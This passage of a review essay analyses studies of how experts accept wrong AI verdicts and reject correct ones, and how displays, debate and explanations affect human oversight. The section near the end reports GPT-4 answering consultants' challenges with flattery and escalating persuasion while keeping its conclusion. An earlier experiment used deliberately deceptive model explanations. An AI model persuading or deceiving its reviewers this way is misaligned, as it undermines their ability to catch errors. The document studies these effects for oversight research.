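| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still missed more than half. The last column is the share of wrong suggestions they caught, and they gave no ratings without the suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether experience made them harder to persuade or just more likely to know the answer.

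Studies of language models also suggest that the effect of advice depends on experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians, but much less so when the output was biased. Specialists did not improve, probably because they had less to learn from the model.

In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (the expert ignored the advice) to 1 (the expert adopted it fully). They sorted participants into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. But the measure combines reliance on good and bad advice, so experienced pathologists may also have ignored more of the AI's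 correct estimates. The least experienced band contained only two people.

Expertise may offer very little protection against a wrong verdict when the expert's knowledge does not apply to the question. Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and colleagues had doctors treat fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The classification was wrong, and the doctors could have discovered this from the patients' recoveries. In one experiment, the patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it was useless. DHInsights reports that their results closely matched those of lay people in an earlier study by the same team. Because the patients were invented, the doctors had to learn from the results they saw, and medical training gave them no clear advantage in doing so.

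This fits the *DeepFact* pilot, where an expert in one area of language-model research made more mistakes on a neighbouring topic. Job titles and years of service may be poor guides to who will catch an error. Knowledge of the particular subject probably matters more, though none of these studies varied it separately from general experience.

In the teacher experiment, the AI label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51 (0.46 points), had a postgraduate degree (0.44), taught humanities (0.53) or rated their technological skills highly (0.49). Years of teaching made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues conclude that confident users of technology are not necessarily better at overseeing it. However, the confidence intervals for some subgroups overlap, so the study does not establish that younger teachers, for example, are more susceptible than older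 ones.

### Confidence and time pressure

Confidence protects an expert from being misled only if it is justified. The experts in *DeepFact* felt highly confident in their unaided answers, which were right 61% of the time. Among the pathologists, each extra point of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI, a small effect that was only borderline significant.

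Each additional point of confidence in the final, aided estimate was associated with a 0.08 increase in reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI follow it more closely. Relying on the AI could also raise confidence, because someone who has moved to the AI's figure now has a second opinion that agrees. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when the AI was present. An expert who feels surer after reading a verdict may therefore be no more likely to be right.

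To test time pressure, the researchers gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a statistically significant increase. But the number of misled cases was 19 of 280 both with and without the countdown.

The misled rate may have differed even though the counts were equal. The pathologists' unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, so they may have had fewer correct answers to abandon. If so, 19 abandoned answers would mean a higher misled rate under time pressure.

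Among the misled cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. The paper interprets this as more severe automation bias, but each condition had only 19 estimates, and they varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also used a countdown, whereas time pressure in a pathology department usually comes from a long queue of cases and builds up over the day.

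### Why the rates differ so widely

Much of the variation comes from the denominators. The studies are easier to compare when results of the same kind stand together.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Correct answers lost, of those a wrong verdict contradicted | 4/23 = 17% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers lost, of those a wrong verdict contradicted | 17/48 = 35% |
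| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct answers lost to wrong advice, of all aided readings | 38/560 = 7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Wrong final answers, of all wrong verdicts | 20/39 = 51% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Wrong final answers, of all wrong verdicts | 61/92 = 66% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong final answers, of all wrong suggestions | 55% to 80%, by experience |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | First diagnoses that matched the AI's error, of consultations where its main suggestion was wrong | 56% visible, 39% hidden |

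Even results of the same kind differ. No study has varied all the likely causes together, but there is some evidence on each.

**How convincing the error looks.** Physicians using CORA gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) when they thought one of its citations supported the wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) when they found no supporting citation. Apparent support also made them more willing to switch when CORA was right, raising the correction rate from 34% to 77%.

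Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign convincing citations to wrong answers, so a physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. There were also few cases (23 and 25), although the difference between the two rates is very large. The researchers propose a better test that would pair right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or merely cover the same topic.

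Experts may be misled less often when they can check the evidence. The physicians had only the passages that CORA supplied, with relevant sentences highlighted, and the researchers asked them not to consult anything else. A passage about the right disease could look like proof even if it did not answer the question. The experts in *DeepFact* could open the sources and look for others, which may be one reason they resisted more wrong verdicts. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify. Access to the evidence doesn't always prevent mistakes, though, since the Greek teachers had the answer in a checklist and many still gave marks far from it.

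**Whether the expert answered first.** The radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a suggestion with each image, so they had no earlier answer of their own to defend. That may help explain why they caught so few of the wrong suggestions, though the veterinary study in the previous section found that answering first had only a small effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that, in a study of explanations from language models, both physicians and lay people deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement. The researchers had not expected the pattern to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

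The studies differed in what experts knew about the AI's reliability. Dratsch and colleagues first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions, which gave them good reason to trust the next one. Chanda and colleagues did not tell physicians in the invitation that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The experts in *DeepFact* knew that both they and the agent made mistakes.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings in a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had received AI training. Each doctor assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which averaged the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95%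 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light gave doctors new evidence about which recommendations were likely to be wrong, as well as reminding them to be careful. The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so we can't tell from it whether a general statement about accuracy would work alone. The overall score also combines cases where the advice was faulty with cases where it was sound, so some of the gain could have come from doctors accepting more good advice.

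**Incentives.** In the teacher experiment, each completed survey earned a charity €0.50, regardless of how accurate the mark was. The Spanish family doctors were not paid. The experts in *DeepFact* had to pass hidden tests to earn their full fee, and they had the lowest misled rate of the groups for which one can be calculated. The tasks and participants differed in so many other ways that this comparison is weak evidence about incentives. Reviewers in real work may have more at stake than these participants, such as a patient's health, but less time for each case. To find out how much incentives matter, researchers would have to give similar experts the same wrong verdicts and vary only the reward for getting the answer right.

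## Why do experts reject correct verdicts?

An expert who keeps a wrong answer after seeing a correct verdict (010) does the same harm as one who gives up a right answer after seeing a wrong verdict (100). A patient sent home with a broken bone is harmed equally whether the doctor missed the fracture and ignored the AI's correct verdict, or saw the fracture but accepted the AI's wrong verdict that there was none.

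Experts kept a wrong answer of their own more often than they accepted a wrong verdict, both in *DeepFact* (eight cases against four) and among the physicians who used CORA, the dermatology agent (61 against 17). This is mostly because the agents were right in most disagreements, so the experts had more chances to reject a correct verdict. Relative to the number of chances to make each error, the two errors were about equally common in each study.

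Experts may keep a wrong answer for several reasons. People tend to *anchor* on their first answer, starting from it and adjusting too little. They may discount advice because they know all their own reasons but only some of the adviser's. They may also doubt the source or not want to take the time to recheck. Each of these produces the same 010, so researchers have to vary the conditions to tell them apart.

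### Holding on to a first answer

In all four medical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, doctors answered before and after seeing an AI's answer. A high value on the paper's self-anchoring measure means the doctors mostly kept their wrong answers when the AI was right. The correction rates in the last column are approximate because they are reconstructed from the paper's other figures.

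| Study | Participants | Cases | AI accuracy | Self-anchoring | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | 120 scans | 80% | 6.94 | 14% |
| Endoscopy | 274 specialists and trainees | Up to 90 video clips | 80% | 1.90 | 35% |
| ECG (heart traces) | 21 medical professionals | 20 traces | 70% | 0.96 | 51% |
| Spinal X-ray | 7 orthopaedists | 12 images | 78% | 0.20 | 81% |

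The radiologists reading knee MRIs corrected about one in seven of the mistakes the AI pointed out, while the orthopaedists reading X-rays corrected about four in five. The X-ray figure probably rests on only about 16 answers, and the X-ray group included residents, who changed their answers most often. About a fifth of all changes in the X-ray study moved away from the AI's answer, so some changes were probably second thoughts rather than responses to the AI. The studies also used different AIs and presented the advice differently, so the contrast does not show that MRI readers are more stubborn.

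The pooled self-anchoring figure, 2.00, mostly describes the endoscopy study, which supplied about 12,000 of the roughly 14,000 pairs of answers. (The participants that the paper lists for each study add up to 314, not to its stated total of 330.)

Comparisons within a study are more informative. When the ECG readers saw only the AI's diagnosis, self-anchoring was 0.51 for novices (95% interval 0.31 to 0.84) and 3.80 for experts (1.71 to 8.42). This implies that novices corrected about 64% of the mistakes the AI pointed out and experts about 23%. Sub-specialists in the MRI study also had higher self-anchoring than other specialists, but the intervals overlapped.

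Campagner and colleagues conclude that explanations made self-anchoring worse in the MRI and ECG studies, but their evidence is weak. In the MRI study, the intervals with and without explanations overlap widely. In the ECG study, doctors saw the diagnosis, answered a second time, and only then read a written explanation. Judging by the paper's figures, that second answer was the baseline for measuring the explanation's effect. By then, the doctors easiest to persuade had already switched, so the correction rate could fall even if the explanations helped. A cardiologist had also deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

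### The same result with an AI label

A doctor may ignore an AI because they are attached to their first answer or because they distrust AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested distrust by giving the same information two different labels. The participants were 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. Each read descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again.

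For 193 of the physicians, the result came from a urine dipstick, which they use routinely. The other 179 learned that it came from an AI tool. The researchers told both groups that their test detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients who had no infection.

The dipstick result moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and the AI result moved them by 7.6 points (41%) less. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians largely ignored the tool, changing their estimate by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% of the dipstick group.

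Bayes' rule gives how much the result should have changed the physician's estimate. A positive result is twice as likely in a patient with an infection as in one without (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it cuts the odds to a third. The table applies the paper's fitted averages to a physician who starts at 50%.

| Result | Bayes' rule | Dipstick group | AI group |
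|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The AI group estimated the risk of infection almost correctly after a positive result but overestimated it after a negative one. Even the physicians who used the AI gave its negative results too little weight, although they responded to its positive results as strongly as the other group did to a positive dipstick. Distrust can explain why a third of the physicians ignored the tool, but not why those who used it underweighted only its negative results. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich suggest that training explains the difference. Physicians learn that a negative dipstick is good at ruling out infection, but they had no such rule for a new AI tool. As a result, physicians in the AI group were 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative result.

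The physicians also explained in their own words how they had decided whether to use the result. Those who ignored the AI more often expressed scepticism or complained that they couldn't see how it worked. Those who used it more often mentioned its accuracy or the amount of data behind it. They gave these reasons after the six cases, so some may be rationalisations. Nobody mentioned legal liability, which rarely falls on individual doctors in Denmark. In national records, the physicians who ignored the AI did not prescribe noticeably worse than the others, although their clinics used email and video consultations less.

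One good reason to give the AI less weight than an equally accurate dipstick is that a dipstick adds new evidence, while the AI's result partly repeated what the physicians already knew. They knew the tool drew on the patient's records, and they had already read about the patient's other illnesses and prescriptions. However, they probably weren't reasoning this way. Later in the experiment, they saw an AI result together with a dipstick result. Those who learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account changed their estimates just as much as those who believed the two were independent.

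Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information. So an expert can give too little weight to an AI's disagreement and still be too reassured when it agrees.

The Danish physicians considered a hypothetical tool once and got no feedback on its accuracy. They might become less sceptical with use, or more sceptical if the tool made an early mistake.

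### When there is no first answer to defend

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who could watch their AI partners succeed and fail. They recorded 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, over 24 competitive matches. Each team chose two AI agents from a pool of 16. In one phase of the game, the players agreed on an initial answer, saw both agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer for points. Across 1,440 such decisions, 42.6% of the teams' initial answers and 81.4% of their final answers were correct.

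Gor and colleagues report an under-reliance rate of 3.7% and an over-reliance rate of 1.5%. These players rejected far less correct advice than the radiologists did, but they often had no firm answer of their own to give up. In 50.7% of cases, the team had no initial answer or had little confidence in the one it had, and it then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time.

The 3.7% also leaves out some failures, because it counts only teams that kept their first answer. It excludes teams that switched from their own wrong answer to one agent's wrong answer, even if the other agent was right. The published totals suggest that when a team was wrong at first and at least one agent was right, the final answer was still wrong about one time in ten.

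Teams found it hardest to correct a wrong answer when one agent repeated it and the other gave the right one. In these cases they kept the wrong answer 60.7% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 57.6%). Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but teams may also have been siding with the two-to-one majority, a sensible rule that failed here. Agreement was usually a good guide, and when teams revised an answer because the agents agreed with each other, they were right every time. Teams that relied on the agents' confidence scores to choose an answer were right only 52.3% of the time.

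In another phase, the agents could answer without asking the players, and a team could mute an agent it no longer trusted. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, so most of this distrust was justified. Teams usually muted agents too late, but in 18% of cases they did so too early, by almost ten questions in a 20-question game. A few early mistakes can therefore lead people to reject a source that would have been useful later.

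### Noticing an error and changing an answer

A transition table records whether an expert's answer changed, but not what the expert thought of the verdict. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded both. It asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten scales from 1 to 5, covering qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. After seeing an AI's score and rationale for each rating, the raters recorded how far they agreed with the AI and could revise their own rating.

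The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away, and 26 of these errors were clear enough to use in the analysis. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

| | Correct AI score | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 960 | 312 |
| Rater disagreed with the AI (1 or 2 out of 5) | 10% | 44% |
| Rater revised own rating | 17% | 21% |

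The raters caught 44% of the planted errors, with 10% false alarms. They caught larger errors more often (55% of those four points off, compared with 29% of those two points off). But they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

The direction of the changes suggests that the experts' revisions did depend on whether the AI was right. Where the AI was correct, nearly all the revisions were improvements, and these improvements made up 16% of all ratings. Where it was wrong, only 17% of the revisions moved towards the planted score and away from the reference answer, which is less than 4% of all ratings. The paper reports the 16% and the 17% side by side, although the first is a share of all ratings and the second a share of revisions.

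An expert who notices an error in the AI's verdict often has no reason to revise their own rating. A rater who gave a video 4 for pacing and sees the AI's false score of 1 should object to the AI's score and keep the 4. The more serious problem is when a rater agrees that the AI is right but leaves their own wrong rating unchanged. To find such cases, researchers need to compare each rater's opinion of the AI's score with what the rater did next, but Dong and colleagues report only separate totals for the two.

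An organisation should therefore ask its experts, for each item, whether the verdict is right and what their final answer is. If experts don't recognise correct verdicts, they may need better evidence or more knowledge of the subject. If they recognise them but don't change their answers, the organisation should look at how much work a change takes and whether experts feel free to admit a mistake.

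Experts in *EduPanel* may have kept their ratings partly to save effort, because revision was optional. None of these studies directly tested the effect of effort. Keeping the first answer isn't always the easiest option, though. The pathologists described earlier had to enter a new estimate for every image, so copying the AI was easy, and they relied on it more when they had only ten seconds.

The revision rates are less certain than 960 ratings would suggest. All the revisions made where the AI's score was correct fell on about 15 of the 80 items, so nearly all 12 raters revised on those items. Independent raters would be unlikely to produce that pattern, but the paper mentions discussion among the experts, which may explain it. In addition, one researcher set the reference answers after reading the AI's comments, and no group rated the videos a second time without the AI.

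### When is it reasonable to reject a correct verdict?

An expert can make a good decision and still be wrong. Suppose an expert cannot judge the agent's rationale and must decide based on the agent's track record alone. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so whichever is more accurate overall will also be right in more of the disagreements.

By this standard, the MRI radiologists had little reason to defer. They were right 79% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time, so adopting its answer in every disagreement would have raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. The AI was right on roughly one scan in six where they stayed wrong, but they could have gained from those scans only by telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The ECG readers had a much stronger reason to defer, since they were right 56% of the time alone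 and the AI was right 70% of the time.

The stakes matter too. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right in a disagreement, *A* the cost of abandoning a right answer and *K* the cost of keeping a wrong one. Switching is the better choice when:

*q* > *A* / (*A* + *K*)

If both possible mistakes are equally bad, an expert who disagrees with the AI should accept its verdict only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. But suppose a doctor suspects cancer, the AI says the lump is harmless, and a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The doctor should then drop the suspicion only if the AI is more than 90% likely to be right. If instead the AI suspected cancer and the doctor thought the lump was harmless, the biopsy would be justified if the AI were more than 10% likely to be right.

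Experts may also know something the AI doesn't. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich point out that such private information can justify not following an AI's recommendation. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient may have seen a symptom that is missing from the records. Private information can't explain the results of the three researchers' own experiment, though, because the physicians had only a written description of each patient.

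The hardest case is a rationale that the expert can't check. The physicians using CORA were far less likely to switch when they found no citation that supported its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. This caution worked against them, because CORA was right in 171 of its 219 disagreements with them. But a reviewer who is new to an agent has no such record to go on, and a fluent rationale is weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

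Rejecting a verdict is therefore reasonable when an expert can't check the rationale and has no good evidence of the agent's accuracy on similar items. It is harder to defend if the expert could open the source in a minute and doesn't. Both cases appear as a 010 if the agent turns out to be right, so experts should record whether they rejected the verdict because they found a fault in the evidence, knew something the agent didn't, or couldn't check the verdict. An organisation can then send the verdicts that experts couldn't check to someone with the right knowledge, or to a third judge who breaks the tie.

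## Should the expert see the verdict, the reasons or only the evidence?

Experts reject some correct verdicts because they can't check the reasons, and accept some wrong ones because the reasons look convincing. An organisation could respond by changing what it shows them. For example, a fact-checking agent produces search results, quotations, an argument and a verdict, and a reviewer could see only some of these. The main experiments on this question recruited paid members of the public, so their results may not apply to trained experts.

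### Ten versions of one fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared ten ways of working with the same AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority view became the reference answer.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted the most relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. Its "confidence" was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

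The AI was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. The team planned to leave only low-confidence sentences to people, so it judged the displays by how accurately people rated these 280.

The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The team had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each of the ten groups had about 72 raters, and all of them could search the web. One group got no AI help, and eight saw different parts of the AI's output. The last group saw a "debate", in which one complete output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

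Nobody answered before seeing the display, so the experiment can't provide a correction rate or a resistance rate. It does show how often people answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and the unaided group provides a baseline for both.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
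| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no help.

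Showing the AI's confidence as well did not prevent harm when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw everything were right 84% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, both they and the raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score did significantly worse than the unaided group, even though the score was always low on these sentences and a notice told raters that the information could be misleading. A verdict on its own helped when the AI was right, and its harm when the AI was wrong fell just short of statistical significance.

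Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, although raters spent longest on that display, so the useful part seems to have been the AI's choice of quotations. That choice also meant the display with quotations was not neutral. The AI had to cite every quotation in its reasoning, so raters saw the passages behind its verdict even when the verdict was hidden.

The advantage of quotations is less certain than the table suggests. The improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a value below 0.006. Quotations also did not significantly outperform the display with reasoning and verdicts. The evidence that they do no harm when the AI is wrong is imprecise too; judging by the margins of error for similar comparisons, they could cause a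 loss of five or six points. However, Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Si and colleagues in which showing retrieved passages also avoided over-reliance.

### The best display depends on how often the AI is right

These results favour quotations partly because the AI was wrong on two in five of the sentences. Let *a* be the share of items on which the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, raters' accuracy would be:

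quotations only: 0.793*a* + 0.640(1 − *a*)

quotations, reasoning and verdicts: 0.86*a* + 0.45(1 − *a*)

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.74. Below that, raters do better with quotations alone, and above it they do better if they also see the reasoning and verdicts. The rates would probably not stay exactly the same, because sentences that are easier for the AI may also be easier for people. But the calculation agrees with the paper's separate finding that some fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

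The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. The last column of the table is the relevant one for an organisation that mainly wants reviewers to catch the AI's errors. For every 100 wrong verdicts, raters with quotations missed 36 and raters with the fuller display missed about 55. Such an organisation might do better to hide the verdict even when the AI is accurate, although its reviewers would then reach the wrong answer more often in cases where the AI was right.

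### Practised raters gained nothing from the quotations

The team later repeated four of the conditions, each with about 470 people from the same pool, many of whom now had practice. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% in the earlier experiment to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full display with confidence scores reduced accuracy to 70.0%. The same display without the scores had no clear effect.

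Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as raters improve. This is plausible, since people who can find good sources themselves gain less from an AI that finds them. But the first result may also have been partly due to chance. In a separate experiment with bonuses for accuracy, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and unaided raters scored 68.9%. The difference was in the same direction but was not significant.

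The researchers also did not randomly assign people to practise. Some weaker raters may have left the pool, and others may have taken part in several conditions and learned from the displays before working unaided. The later experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of skill, but it is a good reason not to assume a display that helps novices will help specialists.

### Presenting the case for both answers

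A debate might protect people from a one-sided argument because it also shows them the case for the other answer. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw a debate did no worse than the unaided group when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%, the lowest of any group.

This was a weak version of debate. The team had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display. Raters may have ignored most of the text, which would explain why the debate neither helped nor hurt.

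*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more interactive version with 192 people from Prolific. Participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They first gave an answer and a probability that it was correct. Half then read arguments for both answers from the AI, a version of GPT-3.5. Everyone questioned the AI in an open conversation and then answered again.

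The researchers chose the questions so that the AI's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants could have scored 75% by finding out that answer and accepting it every time. Their accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant in the planned analysis. In an additional analysis, reading both arguments helped on the questions the AI got wrong. It also made people less confident in the AI's answers, including the correct ones.

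Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the AI had answered wrongly. In 72 of these cases (38%), the participant ended up right. But in 20 of the 72, the AI had switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant no longer had a wrong verdict to catch. In another 40, participants got the AI to contradict itself, combined what they had learned by asking in different ways, or did both. Such questioning worked with this model, but people would find fewer contradictions in a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

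Earlier debate experiments look more encouraging, partly because several of them compared debate with a single adviser whom the researchers told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Anyone who trusted that adviser did badly. Recchia and colleagues recommend a harder comparison, "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it has chosen itself. If the AI is usually right, judges do well by trusting it, and debate has to produce better results than that trust does. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which debate or any similar method had beaten open consultancy.

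A debate can also end with a verdict. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues built ED2D, a system in which two teams of four AI agents argue over whether a claim is true, using passages from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges scores the teams and declares a winner. The system was right on 349 of 448 recent claims (78%) that fact-checkers at the website Snopes had investigated.

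Han and colleagues recruited 200 native English speakers and divided them into eight groups of 25. Four groups judged claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and the other four judged claims it had misclassified. Each participant rated ten true and ten false claims. The table averages the results for true and false claims.

| What participants saw | ED2D right | ED2D wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 66% | 64% |
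| ED2D's debate and verdict | 81% | 47% |
| The Snopes fact-check | 87% | 82% |
| Both | 90% | 72% |

When ED2D was wrong, its debate and verdict lowered people's accuracy by 17 points, about as much as reasoning and verdicts did in the DeepMind experiment. Also showing people a professional's correct fact-check restored most of the lost accuracy, but they still scored 10 points lower than people who saw only the fact-check.

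When the AI was wrong, ED2D did considerable harm and the DeepMind debate did none. Only ED2D named a winner, which suggests that the verdict matters more than the debate format, though the two experiments also differed in the claims debated, the participants and the quality of the arguments. A direct test would show the same ED2D debates to two groups and reveal the judges' decision to only one of them.

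Debates may still have value as training. After the main task, participants who had seen ED2D's correct debates judged ten new claims without help. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had never seen an explanation. People who had seen its wrong debates did not take this test, so we don't know whether those debates also have a lasting effect.

### Research after seeing the answer

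In a second, much more demanding study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether an expert who can look things up is much safer than one who only reads what the AI provides. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through the website Upwork, and each answered 48 questions on the same kinds of topics over several weeks.

For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Everyone gave a new probability, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without generative AI, and then gave a final probability.

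| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

GPT-4 answered 75% of the items correctly, so participants could have matched or slightly beaten these averages by accepting every answer and skipping the research. The research questions did not help. Subject experts examined those for the 12 items GPT-4 got wrong, and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. For those GPT-4 had labelled "high priority", the figure was 55%.

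GPT-4's answer seems to have made people's scores more alike, since the standard deviation was much larger among the ten who worked without it. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, leaving the average unchanged. Ten people are too few to be sure, and they were not part of the random assignment, but an organisation with capable experts should take the possibility seriously.

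Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their own research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. The participants' written comments fit that explanation. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a shorter conference version, quotes one participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right.

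Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 failed on those 12 questions because the available sources are misleading, in which case people could have reached the same wrong answers without seeing its verdict. If the ten unaided researchers were much more accurate on the 12 questions than the other participants, the AI's answer probably caused the others' errors. The paper gives only the unaided researchers' overall accuracy.

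### Explanations that support a wrong label

An explanation can make a wrong verdict more persuasive even if most of it is true. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, give the example of an assistant defending the false claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant could name two processes that manufacturers use and then wrongly blame them for large emissions.

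In one experiment, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI labeled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some of the labels were deliberately wrong. A randomly chosen group saw only the labels, while the rest also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3.

By the paper's regression estimates, wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding wrong explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanations changed participants' beliefs even though all of them had already given a rating.

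The paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be because of the limits of the rating scale rather than because false arguments are more convincing. Someone who rates a true headline at 4.5 can move up by only half a point after an honest explanation, but can move down by 3.5 after a deceptive one. If most people's first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations had more room to change them. A fair comparison would match cases by how far the rating could move.

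Faulty logic made the AI's explanations less misleading in one case. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not support the label than when it did. The same flaw made no significant difference for true headlines that the AI called false. The lower belief in false headlines fits the dermatology study, where wrong answers without a supporting citation seldom misled physicians.

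Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the cause. However, participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed. Neither interpretation applies directly to experts whose knowledge has been tested.

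### Arguing with the model

When reviewers question a chatbot about a rationale they doubt, its replies may only make the original case more persuasive. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies.

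When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, praised their observations and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and advise people to check facts outside the conversation.

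*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports 244 consultants. The figure of 72 probably covers only those who tried to check the output.

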